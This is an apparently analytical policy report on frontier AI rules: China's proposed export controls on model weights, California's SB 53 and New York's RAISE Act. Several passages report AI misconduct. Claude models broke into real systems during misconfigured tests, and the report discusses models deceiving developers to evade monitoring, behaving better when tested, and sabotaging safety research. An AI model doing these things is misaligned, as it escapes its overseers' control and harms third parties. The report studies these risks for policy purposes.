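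The best explanation is probably that companies want to publish for business reasons, the government likes the results, and officials still consider the dangers manageable. Webster expects officials to step in only when risks they can't reduce in other ways outweigh the benefits. They might change their minds if someone showed that a model could help make a pathogen, but they could still allow the weights to be released and require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse such requests. Two months after Webster's article, the government made its first formal move, through export law.

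### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited or restricted exports. According to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), 23 of them are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

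The ministries did not wait for the comments before imposing a registration duty. From the day of the announcement until the revised list takes effect, anyone exporting one of the proposed technologies must first register on a ministry website. Four situations trigger the duty:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad
- a change of the technology's owner or actual controller to a foreign party
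- any other case in which the ministry expressly asks for registration

Exports already under way are also covered. The form mainly records the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, and the technology's purpose and value. The items mentioned in the announcement do not include safety tests, and naming a recipient makes little sense for an open-weight model that anyone with an internet connection can download. Exporters must also judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, which ifeng.com (2026) published in full.

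The draft list would go further and require a licence to export the weights of a model that took 10^26 operations to train, has 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the global top ten. The Californian and New York laws use the same compute threshold, but they require developers that cross it to document and report their risks, not to get permission to send the weights abroad.

The ministry gave safety as one of its reasons. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes its spokesperson warning that AI-driven tools for writing and varying malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure or reach hostile non-state groups. The draft would prohibit exports of that technology and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods of finding software flaws. This fits Webster's expectation that cyber risk could lead Beijing to tighten control. The draft also raises the question of whether the controls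 would cover general models such as K3, which can do some of this work without having been built for it. The spokesperson called the controls precise and limited, which suggests that the ministry is targeting specialised tools.

### A new model of K3's size

Suppose Moonshot trains a new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like K3. That is 40% above the draft's parameter threshold, so the draft would cover the model regardless of its training compute or rank.

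Because the Chinese threshold is set in parameters, the new model could need an export licence and still be too small for the American state laws, which set theirs at 10^26 operations. As a rule of thumb, training compute is six times the parameters times the training tokens. A model of this size would therefore reach 10^26 operations after about 6 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network for each token. If the new model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, it could train on almost 60 trillion tokens before reaching the American threshold. Training on 36 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a large model, would take about 6 × 10^25 operations.

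By the ministry's account, publishing the weights for the first time would count as an export. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the technology exports that would get automatic licences, which are meant to let exporters go ahead practically as soon as they report. A release that wasn't an export wouldn't need even an automatic licence. The announcement excludes only technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, though a company might argue that uploading the weights makes them public and therefore exempt. As worded, the exclusion covers the copies of K3 that have been online since July, but not a model whose weights are still on Moonshot's servers.

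The ministry's answers give these results for the new model:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not an export of the model |
| Lightweight version running on a user's device | Not an export of the model |
| First open release of the weights | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Export, and an automatic licence may apply |
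| Other local installation abroad | Export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Further copies of weights already public | Outside the controls |

These rules put the stricter requirement on the transfer that carries less risk of misuse. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install the model for a single hospital in Singapore, but only an automatic one to release it to anyone in the world, including criminals. The rules make more sense as industrial policy, since a private transfer may give a foreign competitor an advantage, while open release spreads Chinese technology and builds goodwill towards China. The spokesperson promised even easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had launched in July with 29 founding countries.

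The registration duty seems to cover open releases already. An open licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology, which fits the second trigger. On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which reported this, calls the result an approval, but the announcement requires only registration and does not require the exporter to wait for an answer. The CAC's filing looked equally undemanding as written before officials made it a condition of launch, so the text alone does not show how the ministry will use registration. The process has been quick so far, with both companies finishing within six days of the announcement.

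Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. People's Daily called it the largest open model in the world, which means it has at least as many parameters as K3 and is above the draft's threshold. If the draft list covers it, Moonshot should have registered before the release. People's Daily praised the model but did not mention registration. The release at least shows that the new controls had not prevented companies from releasing open models of this size.

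The comment period has ended, but the ministries do not seem to have issued a final list as of early December 2026. If that is right, the registration duty remains in force and the licence requirement is still a proposal, with thresholds that the ministries may change.

In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't stopping the release of open models but is making clear that it can. This seems right. Through registration, the ministry learns of open-weight releases before they happen, which no earlier Chinese rule had clearly ensured. The licence would also let the ministry refuse a release, though under the automatic procedure it would not use that power until it chose to. If officials became alarmed about a particular model, they could remove open release from the list of easy cases. They would have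 to do so before the upload, because export orders like those Washington issued against Anthropic in June could not recall published weights such as K3's.

Some Chinese scholars want permission for open release to depend more directly on how dangerous the technology is. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a filing for basic open-source technology, export controls and a security assessment for frontier technology, and in principle no open release for technology that bears on national security. Huang Li, another scholar, would bar the release of any weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in software. Taken literally, Huang's rule might have stopped the release of K3. Announcement No. 48 resembles Chen's proposal for frontier technology, but without the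 security assessment, and a ministry that doesn't test a model has little basis for judging whether its release is safe.

### Severe risks and the rules that bind

China has started to write about such tests, mostly in non-binding documents. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the committee behind the chatbot tests. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which is about an earlier version, explains that the CAC slowed down on binding law after its generative AI rules and keeps its influence by updating the framework every year. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The newsletter reported that month that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of AI's use in biology. TC260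 also plans standards that would cover a model's life from development to deployment.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment | In force | Providers of public services in mainland China |
| Registration before export | In force since 16 October 2026 | Exporters of the listed technologies |
| Export licence for the largest models' weights | Draft | Nobody yet |
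| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Published | Nobody |
| Standards from development to deployment | Planned | Nobody yet |
| DeepSeek's systemic risk policy | Published around the start of December 2026 | DeepSeek, by its own promise |

The planned standards are only recommendations, but they could still influence companies. The standard for testing chatbots is also a recommendation, and companies follow it because they want the CAC to accept their filings. A standard on cyberattacks or weapons would need a similar incentive to affect open releases, and no authority currently requires developers to pass such a test before a release. The ministry could create that incentive by asking for test results on its registration form.

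Chinese testers would need to put more emphasis on frontier risks to match their foreign counterparts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by CAICT, a state research institute, which found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with the country's laws, policies and values. CAICT also published security assessments of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. State bodies can and do examine open models, but once a model is on thousands of computers, an assessment can only serve as a warning.

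That leaves much to the developers. DeepSeek's policy uses the European Union's term "systemic risk", so the company may have had its European duties in mind. The policy creates no duty that Chinese officials can enforce, whereas a Californian developer has to comply with the safety framework it publishes. According to a figure reported in October 2026, only nine of 857 releases, about 1%, had a public risk assessment before launch. However, there are far fewer than 857 frontier models, and nobody expects a full assessment of every small or slightly modified model. Some developers may also have tested their models without publishing the results. The share among the few dozen most capable models would be more informative.

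Concordia AI reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance set up a new safety department, and, in late October, that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for offensive cyber work. Of these changes, staged release is the most useful for open weights, because the company can watch how people misuse the hosted model while it can still withhold the weights. K3 was hosted for eleven days before its weights were released. Moonshot's curbs on offensive use help on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can try to train the curbs away.

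## California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and incident reports

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. It would have barred a developer from releasing a large model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely. The law firm Pillsbury noted at the time that the bill applied to models costing at least $100 million to train, and that some duties began before training did. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a regulatory board.

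Even the California Legislature's *SB 1047* did not provide for launch approval, because no official would have examined a model before its release. The developer would have decided whether the risk was reasonable, and the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law. But a court would then have judged how dangerous the model was, regardless of what the developer had promised.

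Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, follows those recommendations. It keeps the earlier bill's focus on the largest models, written safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the board.

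Brookings, a think tank, describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and collecting evidence for later regulation. This plan is reasonable if the reports contain evidence that legislators can use and the dangers grow slowly enough for them to act on it.

### Who must do what, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run intended to exceed that number. The count includes any later fine-tuning. The fuller duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a start-up that raised billions from investors but sold little would be exempt from them.

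Under the act, a catastrophic risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a model. The harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so many separate small frauds would not count, whatever their total cost. The act also excludes falls in share prices and the lawful activity of the federal government.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
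| Publish and justify a material change to the framework | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a basic transparency report | All frontier developers | Before or at the moment of deployment |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Large developers | Before or at the moment of deployment |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
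| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | At all times |

The framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. But the act sets no thresholds of its own, and a company could arguably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it consults outside experts where appropriate.

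The basic transparency report includes even less information about danger. It lists the developer's website and a way to contact the company; the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses; and any restrictions on use. A large developer also summarizes its risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. There is no waiting period, so a company can publish the report and launch the model at the same time.

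SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July 2026 was an internal one that it called Model 2, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic chose to discuss Model 2 in public, but SB 53 required only that it send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company that sends them every three months could finish a model, use it heavily for research and launch it before the next summary is due.

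The whistleblower rules are stronger. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

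### Four kinds of incident

The act defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it results in death or bodily injury
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk

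This list is narrow. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Deception is the only listed incident that a developer must report before any harm occurs. It could include deception during a cybersecurity test, because such a test is designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

Some real incidents probably fall outside the definition. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Unless someone got hurt or the damage was catastrophic, these cases would be reportable only if the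 models had deceived Anthropic, and a model that attacks a real system because its testers wrongly told it the system was simulated isn't obviously deceiving anyone.

Anthropic disclosed the cases anyway. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It later scanned roughly 481 million more and found nothing as serious. If the January case had been reportable, the 15-day deadline would have run from August, because the act counts from discovery. This gives developers an incentive not to search their logs, since one that never does may never have a deadline.

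The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year, beginning on 1 January 2027. Until then, the public has no official count of the reports the state has received.

### What the attorney general can do

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement the act prohibits, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and can be up to $1 million per violation. That is by definition less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, but a company could commit several violations, and the act does not specify how to count them. For a first violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

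The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the act sets no fine for those that don't.

SB 53 gives no official the power to refuse a release. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them on to other authorities, but it can't order a test, a delay or a withdrawal. The act provides for injunctions (court orders to do or stop something) only to protect employees. It leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general might seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. The state would still have to show that the developer had broken a rule. A developer can release a model it reports to be dangerous without violating SB 53, as long as the report is honest and the developer's framework permits the launch.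 The act also yields to federal law, so Congress could override it.

### Promises that outsiders can check

In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledges that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. SB 53 tries to encourage that care by making it illegal for a large developer to break a commitment in its published safety framework. Before 2026, a company could ignore a published safety commitment, and outsiders could do little more than complain. Anyone can compare a developer's framework with the documents it publishes at launch, and employees can report what outsiders can't see.

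A company can protect itself by promising less. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for being the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. He considers the compliance framework weaker and complains that it has no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility and says that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

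Amodei may well be right about the need for flexibility, but one would also expect this behaviour under SB 53, because a company has good reason to put its ambitious commitments in the document that cannot lead to a fine. The law only requires a developer to describe its approach to the risks of internal use, so a framework that does this without promising anything specific may comply fully.

Companies can also change their commitments. The act gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, and does not require it to delay new models in the meantime. A company could therefore relax a commitment, launch a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. Giving its reasons publicly might embarrass the company, but it does not need an official to accept them.

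### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that OpenAI had launched the model without the special safeguards the framework required for models with high cyber risk. These safeguards were meant to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

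OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

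The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the new model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This description makes the denial harder to accept without seeing the test results, but it does not prove the allegation, since a long programming task may require much less independence than the framework was meant to address. Calvin also read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

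Disclosure worked in that a small outside group could spot a possible breach within days and get a public answer. A company that had published nothing would have been much harder to challenge. But OpenAI had written the disputed sentence, chosen the tests and judged the results, and the model was already on sale while people argued.

SB 53 does not specify whether an ambiguous framework should be read for or against the company that wrote it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and a similar rule here would give companies a good reason to write clearly. The act excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might therefore not protect it.

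A court may never decide the question. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53, for this launch or any other, seems to have become public by early December 2026. In November the state did sue OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and does not lie about it.

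### What the companies published

The large companies were already publishing most of what SB 53 requires. A developer can include the transparency report in a system card, the long document on a model's abilities and safety tests that leading companies normally release at launch. Under the law, large developers must publish this information, and the state can penalize them for misleading statements in it.

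System cards can also show how limited an outside evaluation was. In September 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, described its work for the system card of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). METR was unpaid and had ten business days of access to the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but sets no minimum level of involvement.

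Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes under its voluntary policy, go well beyond what the law requires. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on misalignment alone and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, highlights the report's awkward disclosure that, over 11 months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

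SB 53 would probably not have forced that disclosure at the time. The act does not count giving third parties access to a model mainly to help develop it as deployment, and this exception seems to cover contractors who provide feedback for training. The report also downgraded a verdict that Anthropic had published in February, so the public had been reading an assessment that was too favourable.

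### What METR saw that the public didn't

In documents published under SB 53, developers may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some redactions are clearly necessary, such as those that hide ways around a company's bioweapon filters. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the best available evidence of how much redactions can change what readers conclude. Anthropic wrote these reports under its own policy, but the same problem would arise in documents required by law.

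In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers or users. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it worried that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was also more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an official deciding whether to approve a launch would not have.

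METR published its review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

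That reason is much less reassuring, because capabilities keep improving. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could see the same overall verdict but not these examples.

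The same thing happened with AI's contribution to AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under double and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with this estimate, and a company could probably defend a similar statement under SB 53 as reasonable and made in good faith. METR still thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

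METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much better access than before for its own assessment of AI R&D acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This concern is fair, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's word for much of the conclusion.

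### Access that the companies can take back

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic announced the access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), after promising stronger outside assessment the month before. Anthropic cannot veto the employees' findings, but it can demand redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

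OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. SE Gyges also quotes METR acknowledging that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and doubts that they would meet the independence rules for accountants. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that it isn't too friendly. The objection about authority is harder to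 answer, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas nothing in SB 53 would stop Anthropic from ending METR's access after a report it disliked. SB 1047 would have required some outside scrutiny through annual audits.

Even if audits were compulsory, auditors would still need definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Anthropic's August report, for example, argues that certain training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a particular kind of hidden misalignment. An auditor can criticise the reasoning behind such a claim, but it is hard to imagine an ordinary test result that would disprove it. Cotra adds that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

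Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. Anthropic aims to finish a proposal on government support for embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. It would cover who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent.

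## New York's RAISE Act: how a ban on unsafe release became a disclosure duty

On 12 June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The bill banned large developers from deploying any frontier model whose use posed an unreasonable danger of mass casualties or enormous damage. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, contained a similar ban. The version of the RAISE Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 has no such ban, and most of its wording comes from SB 53.

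Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 as the legislature had passed it in June, with the ban still in it. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, a database entry on the enacted version, lists a prohibition on deployments that pose risks of critical harm. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed a second act that removed the ban by repealing and replacing the first act's provisions.

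New Yorkers call such a second act a chapter amendment, and it gives the governor a lot of bargaining power. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that lawmakers traditionally hold a bill until the governor asks for it, which can be at the end of the year. In 2023 Hochul waited until 22 December to request a bill banning non-compete agreements, and then vetoed it. She opened negotiations on the RAISE Act with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State (2025), and legislators won only a handful of stronger terms. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) cites a New York Times report that she agreed to sign the original bill if lawmakers made her changes the following year.

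Going by the wording of the two acts, New York had a ban on unreasonably dangerous AI models in force for eight days in March 2026. The December act was due to take effect on 19 March, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The legislature had passed the amendment by then, but Hochul did not sign it until eight days later. The attorney general does not seem to have used the ban. Developers had little reason to prepare for a March start, since Hochul's December announcement had given January 2027 as the starting date, as CIO Dive reported.

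### What the ban would have required

The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. When a person misused the model, the developer was responsible only if its own conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

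The ban also covered some internal use, because it defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model for anything except training, developing or evaluating that model. A company that used an unreleased model to work on its ordinary software would have been deploying it. The exception for development covered only the model being developed, so using one model to build its successor arguably counted as deployment too. The amendment adopted California's definition, which leaves out internal use.

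As under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk first, and a court would have made the final decision if the attorney general sued for a penalty or an injunction. In principle, the attorney general could have asked a judge to block a launch. But developers would not have had to announce launch dates or submit test results, so the state would usually have learned of a danger after the release, too late to stop open weights from spreading.

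The act did not define an unreasonable risk. Courts would probably have borrowed from negligence law, in which judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a model had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $1 million, and a judge might not expect the company to give up $50 million in revenue to avoid it. If the chance were one in ten, the expected loss would be $100 million and the launch would look unreasonable. But nobody knows how to measure that probability. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal risk report, could offer only a best guess. A court would have had to work from similar evidence, with experts on each side disagreeing about it.

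### What else the amendment changed

The June 2025 bill and the December 2025 act have the same text, so this section compares that text with the amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amendment signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonably risky deployment | Forbidden | No ban |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
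| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
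| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | No provision |

Law firms have drawn attention to the 72-hour reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's 15 days. The original act already had this deadline, but the amendment replaced its list of incidents with California's narrow one. Under the original act, a developer would almost certainly have had to report stolen weights within three days, but the final law has the same gap for such thefts as California's SB 53. The original list also included critical failures of the controls around a model, which might have covered the misconfigured tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

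The final act widened coverage in some ways and narrowed it in another. The original applied only to large developers, whereas the final act gives every frontier developer some basic duties. The original also would have exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train, even if they exceeded the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, that would have exempted models trained with between 10^26 and about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which the final act covers. However, the original covered models that a large developer made by distillation (training a smaller model with the help of a larger one) if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the same prices, that is about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the main threshold. The final act has no special rule for distilled models, although distillation is a cheap way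 to pass on dangerous abilities.

*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, correctly says that the amendment ended the deployment ban, but wrongly adds that it dropped an annual audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. The text that Hochul signed in December contained neither. Both provisions presumably come from an earlier draft, since legislators revised the bill twice in the ten days before passing it.

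### The arguments over the ban

Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, asked colleagues whether they would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. The comparison works well for the duty to take precautions, but less well for the ban on unsafe release. Engineers can crash-test a prototype car, but they have no equivalent test of whether a model will help someone kill 100 people.

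Hochul made a similar objection in her signing memo, quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), where she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A company facing a $10 million penalty has a fair complaint if it can't tell in advance what the law forbids. But legislatures often use broad standards such as reasonable care, and courts make them more precise case by case. The replacement is also specific mainly about paperwork. It lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover but lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Hochul and the legislature could have answered the complaint about vagueness more directly by keeping the ban and letting the new office define an unreasonable risk through its rules.

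Industry critics warned that the bill could slow innovation and fragment national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* (2025). Copying California's definitions reduces the fragmentation, because a company can use largely the same documents in both states. But matching California does not explain why the ban was removed. SB 53 does not require anyone to release a dangerous model, so a developer could have obeyed both New York's ban and California's disclosure rules.

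The lobbying changed the bill, which made it easier for the companies to support. 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the act for a year and came out in favour about a month after Hochul signed it. The article gives no source for this timeline, and the four companies may not have wanted the same changes. When they came out in favour, they already knew that the ban would be removed, so their support is weak evidence of what they would have accepted.

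Representatives of the four companies appeared before the New York City Council in October 2026. According to 張, none could clearly say how large the risk of a catastrophe was, and none would promise to automatically hold back a model that failed independent safety tests. Their uncertainty about the risk supports Hochul, because a court would have struggled to judge a risk that the developers themselves can't estimate. Their unwillingness to make that promise supports the sponsors, because a law that relies on companies' own commitments won't make them withhold a model that fails a test.

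### The duties from January 2027

As in California, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers will have to publish a transparency report when they launch a model. New York's additions mostly concern reporting and ownership.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The second trigger stops a company from postponing the deadline by keeping its internal investigation open. The report must say whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can submit reports too. Large developers also send the state regular summaries on internal use, as they do in California.

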